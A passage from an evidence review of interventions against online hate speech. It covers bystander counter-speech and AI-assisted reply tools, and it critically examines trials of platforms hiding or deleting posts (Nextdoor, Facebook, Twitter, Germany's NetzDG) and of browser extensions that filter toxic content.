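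The review also makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. It describes Munger's effect as lasting two months, but his paper reports that the effect had disappeared by then. It also appears to describe the Reddit bot experiment twice, once attributing it to a 2012 paper whose title is about paraphrasing in social conflict.

However, for replies that appeal to religious values, it relies mainly on a review of ways to protect young people from religious hate crime. It omits Siegel and Badaan's Arabic trial, which tested such replies directly on people who were posting sectarian slurs.

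## Can design get bystanders to speak up, and does it sway other readers?

In most trials of counter-speech, researchers wrote or generated the replies. Outside trials, a reader has to decide to write one, and few do. Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024), in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all in the United States. Of these, 22% said they saw hate speech frequently or all the time, but only 8% said they responded to it that often, even with downvotes counted as responses.

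Sites could try to raise that number with counter-speech prompts. No trial appears to have measured whether these prompts reduce hate on a live platform, so the evidence comes from surveys, a simulated site and small studies of writing tools.

### Why people stay silent

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley became known for studying why witnesses to an emergency so often do nothing. They described a series of steps that a witness has to get through before helping, and *I'll be there for you?* (2024) applies this model to online aggression. For hate speech, the steps look roughly like this:

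| Step | What can stop someone | Design that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the post and recognise it as hateful | The hate is implied or coded | Lessons on recognising hate |
| Feel responsible for acting | Many other people have seen it too | Showing people that others can see what they view |
| Know what to say | They can't think of an answer or how to word it | Help with drafting |
| Accept the risk and effort | Fear of retaliation, lack of time | Private reporting, which avoids a public reply |

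Mun and colleagues asked the 330 people who had seen hate speech why they had sometimes chosen not to respond. People could give several reasons:

- They didn't think it would have an impact (73%).
- They didn't want people to get angry or send them threats (31%).
- They didn't know what to say (22%).
- They didn't have time (21%).
- They didn't know how to say what they wanted to say (17%).

The table doesn't really cover the most common reason for not replying, which is that most of these people thought a reply would be pointless. A tool that helps them write one doesn't give them any reason to think otherwise. They may be right, at least about the person who posted the hate, because most people in Gennaro and colleagues' trial left their tweet up.

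The fear of retaliation is reasonable too, because many of the answers in that trial were hostile. Mun and colleagues also interviewed ten activists who regularly answer hate, and one said, "The less I say, the less room I give people to attack."

In *Behind the Counter* (Ping, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 458 American adults each wrote replies to three hateful posts and rated what usually puts them off replying. Women, younger people, those with more education and those who often see hate were more worried about exposure, retaliation and harassment by third parties.

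People with these fears also tended to rate their own replies as more effective, though nobody checked whether those replies would have worked. If they are right, fear is keeping some of the people who are best at replying from doing so, and those people least need help with wording.

### Making people feel watched

DiFranzo, Taylor and colleagues (2018) tried to make bystanders feel more responsible. According to a Cornell University press release published by Newswise, they built EatSnap.Love, a simulated food-photo sharing site. Nearly 300 people used it and saw four bullying messages, such as "This photo is uglier than you, and that's saying something."

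The researchers varied whether the site showed people the size of their audience and whether it told them that other users were alerted whenever they read a post. People who received this information were more likely to intervene, which the researchers attributed to a greater sense of accountability and personal responsibility.

Bystanders did more flagging, which means reporting a post to the site. The press release doesn't say how much flagging rose or mention any increase in replies. Flagging is much easier than counter-speech because people don't have to think of anything to say, and the bully usually doesn't find out who reported them.

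The same design may not produce more replies. Latané and Darley found that each witness is less likely to help when there are more witnesses, which is called the bystander effect. Ping and colleagues cite several studies that found the same pattern in online harassment. Telling people that 400 others are watching might make them more likely to press a report button but less likely to argue in public.

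The messages on EatSnap.Love were also insults aimed at individuals, not hate speech. With hate speech, people's willingness to act may depend on which group is attacked. Ping and colleagues mention research in which bystanders were more willing to confront misogyny than homophobia. And because the site was simulated, participants did not risk their real reputations.

### Help with writing a reply

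CounterQuill is a website that teaches people to write counter-speech. Ding, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing*, describe how it works:

1. The user reads a short lesson on hate speech and counter-speech, then takes a four-question quiz.
2. They highlight the words in a hateful post that identify the target and the words that dehumanise them. They then answer two questions, about the stereotype behind the post and how it might affect the target.
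3. The site turns their answers into a first draft. They can edit it themselves or select a sentence and ask a language model to rewrite it, for example to make it more empathetic.

Twenty people tried CounterQuill and took an average of 41 minutes to answer one post. In interviews, 14 of them said the reply felt like their own, and many said they had become more confident. One said they "might have been more offensive" without the two questions.

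The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether people would have written equally good replies without the site. Some results may also only show that people remembered the lesson. After CounterQuill taught them that empathetic replies are effective, 19 of the 20 participants said such replies could calm a conflict or make people reflect.

Few people will spend 41 minutes answering a stranger. Schmidt and Koch (2026) tested a quicker method in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*. The user enters a hateful comment and their own idea for an answer into a browser extension, and a language model offers three replies that the user can edit and copy.

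Ten people answered three hateful posts without help, then answered the same posts again with the extension. The average time per reply rose from 2.5 minutes to 3.9 with the extension. Four people became more willing to post their replies under their own name, two became less willing, and four did not change.

Other participants rated the assisted replies more empathetic, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.1. But the raters barely agreed with one another, and everyone had already practised on the same posts.

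Some participants disliked the empathy. One, who didn't understand at all, objected to the stock phrase "I understand where you're coming from". The extension used Llama 3.3, an old model, and a newer one would probably write less generic replies. But Schmidt and Koch had instructed the model to put its guidelines, including empathy, ahead of what the user asked for, so a better model would still add empathy when an angry member of the targeted group didn't want it.

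In Mun and colleagues' survey, 58% said a tool that suggests relevant facts would be useful, more than chose any other writing aid. Several of Schmidt and Koch's participants also asked for help with factual arguments.

Both tools help people who have already decided to answer. Some of Schmidt and Koch's participants doubted that they would write counter-speech outside the study, and no participant posted a reply on a real site.

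Even a prompt that persuaded people to reply might not get many posts deleted. Ding and colleagues cite a study of 963 people in which only 3.1% said they would answer hate with counter-speech. Suppose a prompt raised this from 3% to 5%. If 1,000 people each saw a different hateful post, 20 more would reply. In Gennaro and colleagues' trial, it took about 28 replies to get one extra deletion, so these 20 would probably produce one at most.

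If a classifier prompted bystanders to reply, some of the posts it flagged would be harmless. These mistakes matter less than they would with automated replies, because a bystander can read the post and decide that it doesn't need an answer. The case for these prompts depends mostly on whether replies help the targets of hate or influence other readers.

### How bystanders react to a bot

*Echoes of Norms* (2026) studied readers who dislike hate speech but usually say nothing. Its 52 participants in China, aged 18 to 27 and mostly undergraduates, browsed an imitation of the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

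Each person picked eight questions on topics such as gender or ethnicity. They read some neutral answers, then a hateful one, and filled in a short survey. They then saw a reply from Civilbot, which the site labelled as its official bot, and filled in a second survey. GPT-5 had written the replies in eight styles, which differed in whether they asked a question, whether they were friendly or sharp, and whether they appealed to reason or emotion.

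People generally found Civilbot credible and took its replies as a sign that the community doesn't accept hate. But many found its reasoning shallow or "too AI-like". Appeals to reason usually did better than appeals to emotion, especially when the tone was friendly.

Civilbot had a small and mixed effect on people's willingness to speak up. Some saw its replies as an example to follow, while others felt no need to reply because it had answered for them. A poor reply discouraged some people and annoyed others so much that they wanted to step in themselves.

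Some people left it to Civilbot to object to hate, which is a problem for any site that hopes a bot will encourage counter-speech. If enough readers do the same, fewer people could object even while the total number of objections goes up.

These findings are based on what people said immediately after reading a reply. Every hateful post got a reply, so there is no control condition to show how people would have answered without one. The researchers also screened out people who endorsed hate speech, so we can't tell from the study whether counter-speech changes the minds of readers tempted to agree with a hateful post.

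### What comments do to a post's readers

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, ran a much larger experiment on how comments on a Facebook post affect people who see it. With Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, they advertised posts about environmental justice to about a million people in March and April 2025.

Chance decided whether people saw a post with no comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones, or one of each. Facebook users had written all the comments during an earlier campaign, and software hid any new ones so that later viewers wouldn't see them. These are approximate rates, which combine the control group's results with the estimated effects:

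| Per 100,000 people reached | No comments | Two supportive | One of each | Two opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the post | 254 | 303 | 303 | 302 |
| Reactions, comments and shares | 20 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Clicked the link | 228 | 231 | 240 | 262 |

Comments of any kind led more people to open the post, probably because Facebook shows the number of comments before anyone can read them. Beyond that, only the two opposing comments had a significant effect, increasing clicks on the link by 15%, and reactions, comments and shares by 43%.

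The 43% increase is small in absolute terms, about 77 reactions, comments and shares compared with 53, in groups of roughly 264,000 people each. The increase in clicks involves far more people, about 690 compared with 600. Most of the extra reactions, comments and shares supported the post, perhaps because people who saw it attacked wanted to defend it.

However, more engagement didn't mean more support. Donati and Song also ran a survey experiment in which 3,868 Americans saw similar posts with supportive comments, opposing comments or none. Opposing comments shifted people's attitudes away from the organisation's position by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. The share willing to donate possible lottery winnings to Color of Change also fell, from 73% to about 68%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or willingness to donate.

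None of these comments was counter-speech, because the posts weren't hateful. But counter-speech under a hateful post is also an opposing comment. If readers responded to counter-speech in the same way, it would make them less sympathetic to the post, as counter-speakers hope, but it would also draw more attention to the post and rally people who agree with it. One person in Mun and colleagues' survey had stayed silent because they didn't want to "help the comment have more impact".

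There are good reasons not to rely on that comparison. Every post in the experiment was progressive and nearly every opposing comment was conservative, so Donati and Song can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of conservative opinions. Most of the comments also gave no reasons, whereas a good reply to hate might give some.

Engagement fell in the Polish experiment by Podolak and colleagues, which tested actual counter-speech. This is more direct evidence about replies to hate, though it covers only tweets about Ukrainian refugees. So we shouldn't assume that answering a hateful post will spread it further.

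Hate also often appears in the comments under someone else's post. Someone who replies to it there is defending the original post, so the closest match in Donati and Song's experiment is the group that saw one comment of each kind. That group's engagement fell between that of the other two comment groups, but the differences were too uncertain to conclude much.

The survey experiment did not test supportive and opposing comments together, so we don't know whether a supportive comment would have offset the harm an opposing one did to donations. People who saw no comments donated more often than those who saw opposing ones. Hiding hateful comments might therefore work better than answering them for an organisation whose posts attract hate, but nobody has compared the two.

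## What changes when a platform hides or removes offensive posts?

In two trials on Nextdoor, people saw fewer offensive posts and comments when the platform hid them, but almost nothing else the researchers measured changed. These trials are weaker evidence than they look, because participants hardly ever saw or wrote anything offensive. On Facebook, people broke the rules less after the site deleted one of their comments, but not after it hid one. The main reason is probably that Facebook told people about deletions but not about hiding.

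### The two Nextdoor trials

Both trials measured offensive text in general, not hate speech. In 2022, Grüning and Katsaros studied a filter that hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had already read the comment by then, so the filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%.

In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor didn't wait for reports. It used Perspective API to score posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. Each trial compared 50,000 people who had the filter with 50,000 who didn't:

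| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 30 days | 60 days |
| Offensive posts seen per person, without and with the filter | Not measured | 0.085 and 0.004 (−95%) |
| Offensive comments seen per person, without and with the filter | 2.35 and 2.07 (−12%) | 0.237 and 0.071 (−70%) |

The researchers also tracked people's visits, what they viewed and wrote, and how often they reacted to posts. The only significant change in these measures was in the second trial, where the average toxicity of the comments people saw fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it.

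In both trials, there was little offensive content for the filter to hide. The first filter spared each person about 0.28 offensive comments in 30 days, and the second about 0.25 offensive posts and comments in 60 days, or one for every four people. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that the first filter was weak, and argue that the second trial answers this objection because its filter was so much stronger. It was stronger in percentage terms, but it doesn't seem to have spared people more offensive content, though the comparison is loose because the trials defined "offensive" differently.

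The researchers looked more closely at 40,000 people from the second trial. In the month before it began, 93% of them had seen no offensive posts or comments, and 69% hadn't visited Nextdoor at all. Hiding posts would be unlikely to change the behaviour of people who would never have seen them. Among the 2,828 people who had seen something offensive, the filter still had no detectable effect on what they wrote, but that is a small group for detecting changes in a rare behaviour.

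### How big a change could the trials have missed?

According to Grüning and Katsaros, the trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. For rare behaviour it can be many times larger than the average, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations may not be small compared with the average.

In the second trial, the average person wrote about 0.002 offensive comments in 60 days, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is 0.001 comments, or half the average. If the filter had cut offensive comments by a third, the researchers would quite possibly have missed it.

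People wrote an average of 0.002 offensive comments each in two months, or only about 100 per group of 50,000. If the filter had reduced that by 6%, about as much as Twitter's reconsider prompt reduced offensive replies, the group would have written six fewer comments. The experiment would have needed roughly three million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% reduction.

Twitter needed far fewer people for its trial because all of them had just written an offensive reply. They each sent around 3,000 times as many offensive replies in six weeks as the average Nextdoor member wrote in 60 days.

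The trials were much better at measuring common behaviour. The published averages and test statistics imply roughly these 95% margins of error, as a percentage of the control group's average:

| Measure | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to Nextdoor | ±1% | ±2% |
| Ads viewed | ±2% | ±6% |
| Comments written | ±7% | ±9% |
| Offensive comments written | ±37% | ±40% |

There is good evidence that the filters didn't drive people away. The best estimates are that visits fell by about 0.5% in the first trial and 0.7% in the second. Both are compatible with no change, and a fall of more than 3% is unlikely in either trial. Platforms have reason to worry about losing visits because, as Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018, posts tend to get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules.

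The evidence on advertising is less reassuring. In the second trial, people with the filter viewed about 5% fewer ads than expected, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 11%. The drop could easily be due to chance, but a company that depends on advertising would want a more precise estimate. Hiding toxic posts may also reduce engagement more on sites that have more of them, since a browser-extension trial in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) found a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping people engaged.

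Grüning and Katsaros support their conclusion with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the filter had an effect and that it had none. A factor of 0.1 means the data are ten times as likely if the filter had no effect as if it had one. Most of the measures in the second trial had factors around 0.1, which the researchers describe as moderate to strong evidence that the filter had no effect.

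But to save computing time, they calculated these factors from random samples of 1,000 people. The factor for views of offensive comments was also 0.1, even though the full data clearly show that the filter cut those views by 70%. Because the test indicated no effect despite such a large drop, its results of no effect on other outcomes are weak evidence.

### Readers and authors

The trials also didn't test what happens to people when a platform hides their posts, because Nextdoor randomized whose newsfeeds it filtered, not whose posts it hid. It hid offensive posts from the feeds of people in the treatment group, whichever group the author was in.

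The trials therefore test whether people write fewer offensive comments when they read fewer. Hiding a post could affect its author differently. The author might get fewer replies and lose interest, or get less encouragement from people who agree with them.

Grüning and Katsaros suggest that filtering didn't change behaviour because it is silent, and that users might write less offensive content if the platform told them it had filtered their posts. The idea is sensible, but their trials provide no evidence for it, because Nextdoor silently hid posts by users in both groups.

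### Comparing comments on either side of a threshold

A platform could study how moderation affects authors by hiding or deleting their comments at random, but it would have to leave some harmful comments up on purpose. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, avoided this problem by using thresholds that Facebook already had. They analyzed 412 million public English-language comments that US adults wrote between June and August 2022.

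A classifier scored each comment for breaking Facebook's rules on violence and incitement, so the results apply to threats and calls for violence, not to hate speech or rudeness in general. If a comment's score passed one threshold, Facebook hid it from everyone who hadn't changed a setting to show all comments. If the score passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and sent the author a warning.

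To measure the effect of deleting violent comments, researchers can compare people whose comments scored just above Facebook's threshold for deletion with people whose comments scored just below it. The comments in the two groups are almost the same, so if the people who wrote them behave differently afterwards, the likely reason is what Facebook did. Comparing everyone whose comments were deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write violent comments differ in many ways from people who don't. The method is called regression discontinuity because researchers look for a sudden jump in the results at the threshold.

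Facebook's thresholds weren't perfectly strict. Moderators might delete a low-scoring comment that someone had reported, and other systems sometimes spared a high-scoring one. The researchers corrected for this, as in the following example with invented numbers:

1. Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it.
2. In the following week, authors just below the threshold break the rules 0.23 times on average, and authors just above it 0.17 times.
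3. Deleting an extra 50% of comments therefore prevented 0.06 violations per author, so each deletion prevented 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12.

The researchers also compared how people on the two sides had behaved before the comment in question and found no significant difference, which suggests that the commenters were similar.

Here are the estimated effects on people who had no recent violations. "Violations" are comments that Facebook later hid or deleted, and each column gives the total since the first comment:

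| Effect per person | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: violations | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Deletion: all comments and posts | −4.6 | −5.7 | −4.0 (not significant) | −2.0 (not significant) |
| Hiding: violations (none significant) | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

People just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the first week, so deletion cut violations by about half. Among people who had broken the rules before, deletion prevented about 0.28 violations per person over 28 days.

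Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion has a lasting effect on rule-breaking but only a temporary one on how much people post. "Lasting" is somewhat overstated, because about 60% of the reduction in violations over four weeks came in the first week. This suggests that the effect got much weaker, although the estimates for longer periods cover fewer people and are less certain.

People also posted about a third less in the first week. If they had broken the rules just as often per comment, violations would still have fallen by a third, so most of that week's improvement may come from people posting less. It is hard to tell whether their posting later returned to normal, because the 28-day estimate is consistent with anything from ten fewer comments and posts to six more.

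The finding that hiding had no effect is more convincing than Nextdoor's. The seven-day analysis of hiding covered more than 700,000 people who had just written a borderline violent comment. At most, hiding prevented about 0.01 violations per person in the first week, less than a tenth of what deletion prevented. But the study only measures effects near the thresholds, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook silently hid more extreme comments.

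### Was it the notice?

Facebook warned people when it deleted a comment but not when it hid one, and Grüning and Katsaros think this explains why only deletion worked. The thresholds support this explanation. Comments just below the deletion threshold were above the hiding threshold, so Facebook had already hidden most of them, and few readers would have seen the comments on either side of the deletion threshold. The main difference for commenters was that those whose comments were deleted got a warning.

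Comparing the effects of hiding and deletion is less fair. Comments near the higher threshold were probably worse, and the people who wrote them may have had more bad behaviour to correct than those whose comments Facebook hid. But this doesn't explain why deletion worked better than hiding among people with nearly the same score.

Another result seems to count against the notice as the explanation. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting a comment led to about 0.9 fewer violations by other people, who received no warning and saw no sign that a comment had disappeared. Without the deletion, these threads averaged about 1.5 further violations in total. Deletion had no detectable effect in longer threads.

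Perhaps some people had chosen to see all comments and would have replied in kind to the deleted one. The warning may also have led the comment's author to leave the argument, giving everyone else less to be angry about. It isn't clear from the study which of these happened.

Even if the notice made the difference, it may have worked as a threat rather than as information. Facebook's message was a warning, and people who had recently broken the rules also couldn't post for a day, which the researchers left out of their counts. A neutral message such as "we have hidden your comment" might have much less effect. But the fairness message Facebook sent after removals did reduce rule-breaking, which suggests that threats aren't the only thing that works.

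A platform could find out by hiding comments as usual and randomly assigning their authors to one of three groups:

- those who hear nothing
- those who learn that the platform has hidden their comment, and why
- those who learn this and also get a warning about penalties

All three groups' comments would be equally hard to see, so the experiment would not expose readers to more abuse. The first group might be a problem in the European Union because, as Grüning and Katsaros note, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify people when removing or demoting their posts.

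Notices have drawbacks too. They would also go to people whose posts the classifier had wrongly flagged, and people who set out to harass others would learn from them which wording to avoid.

### Reporting hateful tweets at random

Outside researchers can't delete posts, but they can report them. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected 6,148 tweets, of which 98% contained a slur about disability and the rest a term used to deny the Holocaust. He reported a randomly chosen half to Twitter as hateful. Twitter's rules covered both terms, but when he had several people label each tweet, the majority label was hate speech for only 30% of the tweets and merely offensive for 61%.

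Twitter doesn't normally tell people that someone has reported them, so reporting should affect them only if Twitter takes action. In the three weeks after their tweets were reported, users were about as active as the control group, and a similar share of their tweets were highly toxic. Jiménez-Durán concluded that content moderation does not seem to change how users behave.

The experiment is a very weak test of that claim because Twitter removed few of the reported tweets. It removed 3.5% of them and 2.1% of the others, so reporting led to about 43 extra removals among some 3,000 people. Even if all 43 users had stopped posting hate, the average amount of hate posted by the whole group would have fallen by only about 1.4%. Twitter probably also locked some accounts temporarily without any public sign, which would make the test somewhat stronger. But 71% of the users already seemed to have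 reduced visibility when the experiment began, so it mostly compares some moderation with slightly more.

More surprisingly, reporting a reply that attacked someone increased the time its target spent on Twitter by 13 minutes a week, or 13%. (Most of the tweets were replies, and Jiménez-Durán estimated the time from how much people tweeted and liked.) In ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), he argues that reporting therefore seems to have increased the time people spent on Twitter overall. If so, acting on hate would be profitable for platforms.

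The increase is statistically significant, and the experiment's registration, *Content Moderation and Online Behavior* (2021), listed effects on other users as a main outcome. But it is hard to believe. If the extra 1.4% of removals caused the whole increase, each target whose attacker lost a tweet would have had to spend about 15 more hours a week on Twitter, when the targets averaged only about an hour and a half. Even if Twitter had also secretly penalised one in ten of the reported users, their targets would have had to more than double their time on Twitter.

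Jiménez-Durán suggests that some targets had reported the tweets themselves and were pleased to hear that Twitter had acted. This may have happened, but it could hardly explain an average increase of 13 minutes. Someone should repeat the experiment before platforms rely on its result, ideally on a site that acts on more reports.

He also surveyed 3,027 Twitter users in the United States. Their median guess was that Twitter removed 36% of hateful tweets or suspended their authors within a month. In his own sample, the figure was between 4% and 9%, depending on how many labellers had to agree that a tweet was hateful. If people who post hate also overestimate how often Twitter acts, they may fear punishment less once they see how rare it is.

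### Germany's law on removing hate

The studies so far cover what individuals did online. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) lets researchers study whether removing hate also reduces violence offline. The law took effect in October 2017 and threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to promptly remove illegal hate that users had reported.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) first looks at tweets containing the German word for "refugee", comparing users who should have been most affected by the law with everyone else, before and after it took effect. Toxicity fell by 19% among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law, and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD.

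The 19% is probably too high. The researchers picked these users for their high toxicity before the law, so their scores would tend to fall afterwards even without it, through regression to the mean. That fall would have coincided with the law taking effect, because the selection period ended then. The figure for AfD followers doesn't have this problem, since the researchers didn't choose them by their toxicity scores.

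Neither figure shows that people wrote less hate. The researchers could collect only tweets that were still online, so every toxic tweet that Twitter removed lowered the average, even if its author kept posting as before. Removal still improves what readers see. Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of removing toxic tweets from that of discouraging people from writing them.

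They also found that the number of users on platforms covered by the law rose by 8%, compared with other websites and other countries. This fits the idea that moderation makes a site more attractive, but the other websites were Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, which people use for different reasons. Only Germany had the law, so anything else that made social media more popular there at the time would also look like an effect of the law.

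To study violence, the researchers used a record of 10,080 attacks and other incidents against refugees in Germany from 2016 to 2019. They compared towns that had many AfD followers on Facebook with towns that had few. If online hate contributes to violence, removing it should reduce violence most where more people were reading it. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the law's effect, because incidents had been falling across the country since early 2016.

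Incidents fell more in towns with more AfD followers. The researchers report a 1% larger reduction for each standard-deviation increase in followers per person. This figure may be too low, because they treated a change in a transformed count as a percentage, which is a poor approximation when most towns have no incidents in most quarters. As a share of the average before the law, the same estimate is closer to 7%.

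The result held up well when the researchers checked it. Towns with many and few AfD followers had followed similar trends before the law, and the difference remained after they accounted for how many refugees lived there, how people voted and how many used Facebook. In towns where many people voted for the AfD, incidents rose relative to other towns, so a general calming of far-right areas can't easily explain the fall. But something else in late 2017 could still have affected the AfD's Facebook followers in particular.

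A separate analysis compared Germany with a mix of 21 other countries, weighted to match Germany's earlier trend in hate crime. It suggests the law prevented about 250 violent hate crimes a year. Unlike the comparison between towns, this estimate covers attacks on all groups.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues think the law prevented attacks by making it harder for attackers to find each other online. A large German household survey found no improvement in attitudes towards refugees, and the law's effect on attacks by groups was twice as large as its effect on attacks by individuals. The difference between group and individual attacks is weak evidence, because the number of attackers was known in only 9% of cases. Group attacks were also more common than attacks by individuals in those cases, so the law may have reduced both kinds by a similar proportion.

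Unlike the Facebook study, this research can't show whether hiding posts would have worked as well as deleting them. The law led platforms to remove posts, but it also gave users a new way to report them and may have made people afraid of prosecution. If violence fell because hateful posts reached fewer people, hiding posts silently could also help, even if it doesn't change what their authors write next.

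Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, suggest having language models soften hateful posts instead of removing them. This would keep the poster's opinion in the debate, but unless the poster agreed to the change, the platform would be publishing words under their name that they never wrote.

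## What do browser tools do for the people who install them?

Readers can install a browser extension that hides offensive posts on their own screen, without waiting for the platform to act. Researchers have used such extensions to study what happens when people see less toxic text. In a six-week trial with 742 people, participants spent less time on Facebook and wrote posts that were less toxic. In a later trial of a similar extension, participants became more anxious and depressed. Both extensions hid toxic text of any kind, so neither trial shows the effect of hiding only hate speech.

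### How an extension changes a page

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, give instructions and free code for building extensions that alter social media feeds. Such an extension usually works like this:

1. The user installs it and gives it permission to read and change pages on certain sites.
2. As the site loads each batch of posts, the extension reads them. It can take them from the page itself or intercept the data that the site sends to fill the feed.
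3. It sends the text of each post to a classifier, often on a server that the developers run, and compares the score with a threshold.
4. The extension changes the page. It can delete the post and close the gap, cover it, label it, reword it or move it down the feed, for example by 100 places.

A browser extension needs to hide toxic posts quickly, because people will notice a post that vanishes while they are reading it. In the trial with 742 people, the extension typically took 0.4 seconds to hide a tweet. Sites usually load posts before the user scrolls down to them, so the extension probably hid most toxic tweets before the user reached them. On X and Reddit, the extension used by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* kept every new post invisible until the classifier had scored it.

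When the extension hid a Reddit comment, it also hid the replies beneath it, even polite ones. On Facebook, it couldn't remove comments reliably, so it replaced them with the words "Deleted comment".

A browser extension can't change what people see in phone apps, where most social media use happens. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who ran the trial with 742 people, deliberately recruited desktop users, but even for them only about 60% of Twitter use was on a computer. The extension hid 7.2% of the Twitter content in their browsers, but only about 4.4% of everything they would have seen on Twitter.

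A browser extension changes only the screens of people who install it, so researchers can't use one to find out what would happen if a whole community saw less hate at once.

Extensions also have to work with the posts the site sends. They can easily move a bad post down, but moving good posts up is harder because the site may not have sent any, and the developers then have to find some elsewhere. Site redesigns can break an extension too, which is one reason Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues covered only three sites.

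Users give up some privacy in return. To find the toxic posts, the extension has to scan every post, and it usually sends the text to someone else's server, though the friends who wrote the posts haven't agreed to this.

### Tools anyone can install

In 2019 Jigsaw released Tune, an experimental extension for the Chrome browser. Users turn a dial to choose how much toxicity they want to see in comments, and Perspective API scores each comment for toxicity. Any copies still in use will lose those scores when Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, unless Jigsaw connects them to another classifier.

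Two Indian organisations, Tattle and the Centre for Internet and Society, designed Uli for people who face gendered abuse. It blots out slurs in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, and lets users save abusive posts as evidence. Uli relies largely on a list of slurs that activists and researchers compiled, so it should keep working after the closure of Perspective API. However, a list misses hate that contains no slur.

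Newer tools use language models. *DetoxAI*, by Grisha UA, is a filter for X, Reddit and Facebook that combines a built-in classifier with an AI service the user can connect. Mozilla's add-on store listed it with one user, which suggests that writing such a tool is now easier than getting people to install it.

No published trial appears to have tested whether Tune, Uli or DetoxAI helps its users. The evidence comes from extensions that researchers built for their own experiments.

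### Six weeks without toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues have revised their paper on the toxicity-hiding trial several times. In the latest revision, from May 2026, they report that hiding toxic text reduced the time people spent, how much content they consumed, how many adverts they saw and how toxic their own writing was. The detailed figures below come from the January 2025 version.

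In July 2022 the researchers advertised on Twitter for American adults who used desktop computers. They offered a prize draw and a possibly better experience on social media, but didn't mention toxicity, so that people wouldn't join because they wanted a filter. For two weeks the extension only recorded what each person saw and did. Then, without notice, it began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for the 391 people in the treatment group, but not for the 351 in the control group.

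For English text, the extension used an open-source classifier called Detoxify and hid anything that scored above 0.3, which is a low threshold. Perspective API, which uses a similar scale, scores the post "What is so difficult to understand? I hate Mondays." at 0.29. In total, the extension hid 6.6% of the content the sites would otherwise have shown, or roughly 20 posts and comments per person per day.

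The researchers then compared how much each group had changed since the first two weeks. The intervals here follow from the published standard errors:

| Outcome per person per day | Effect of hiding toxic text | 95% interval | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Facebook | −1.3 | −2.1 to −0.5 | −9% |
| Minutes on Twitter | −0.4 | −2.3 to +1.6 | −1% |
| Minutes on YouTube | −0.6 | −1.1 to −0.1 | −7% |
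| Adverts seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −3.1 to −1.5 | −27% |
| Adverts seen on Twitter | −0.6 | −1.2 to +0.1 | −6% |
| Average toxicity of own Facebook posts (0 to 1) | −0.011 | −0.022 to 0 | −30% |
| Average toxicity of own Twitter posts (0 to 1) | −0.019 | −0.031 to −0.007 | −25% |
| Minutes on 38 other social sites | +1.8 | +0.2 to +3.4 | +22% |

People seem to have shifted time to other social media sites more than they cut back overall. They spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three filtered sites and 1.8 more on others such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

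Any one platform loses little revenue per person. At Facebook's 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand advert views, showing someone 2.3 fewer adverts a day would lose it about 65 cents over the six weeks. But if a platform applied such a filter to everyone and lost a quarter of its advert views, the total loss would certainly be noticeable.

### How solid are these results?

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. People's habits persist from day to day, so 56 days of data from one person provide much less information than one day each from 56 people. When the researchers grouped each person's days together, the fall in the overall engagement index was significant only at the 10% level. That implies a margin of error about three times as wide as in their main analysis. If the margin for time on Facebook doubled, its interval would include zero.

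The result for time spent also changed between versions. In a January 2023 draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported that hiding toxic text did not change how long people spent on Facebook or Twitter. In both versions, Facebook showed them 23% fewer posts and comments, so that finding is more robust.

The trial also lacked a group whose extension hid harmless posts at random. Hiding a post also hides its comments, which leaves less to read and click on, so people might have used the feed less whatever the hidden posts contained. The researchers partly dealt with this by counting hidden posts as if people had seen them, but they couldn't count the arguments people would have had in the comments.

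On Twitter, the extension also opened the "Show more replies" section, where Twitter puts the nastier replies. It did this for both groups to make the difference between them larger. The control group saw more toxic replies than it normally would, so a filter may have a smaller effect in ordinary Twitter use.

The fall in the toxicity of people's own posts is the most interesting result for reducing online hate, and it stayed significant when the researchers grouped each person's days. The average score fell by only 0.019, but most posts score close to zero. The drop is about what one would see if two or three in every hundred tweets went from highly toxic to harmless.

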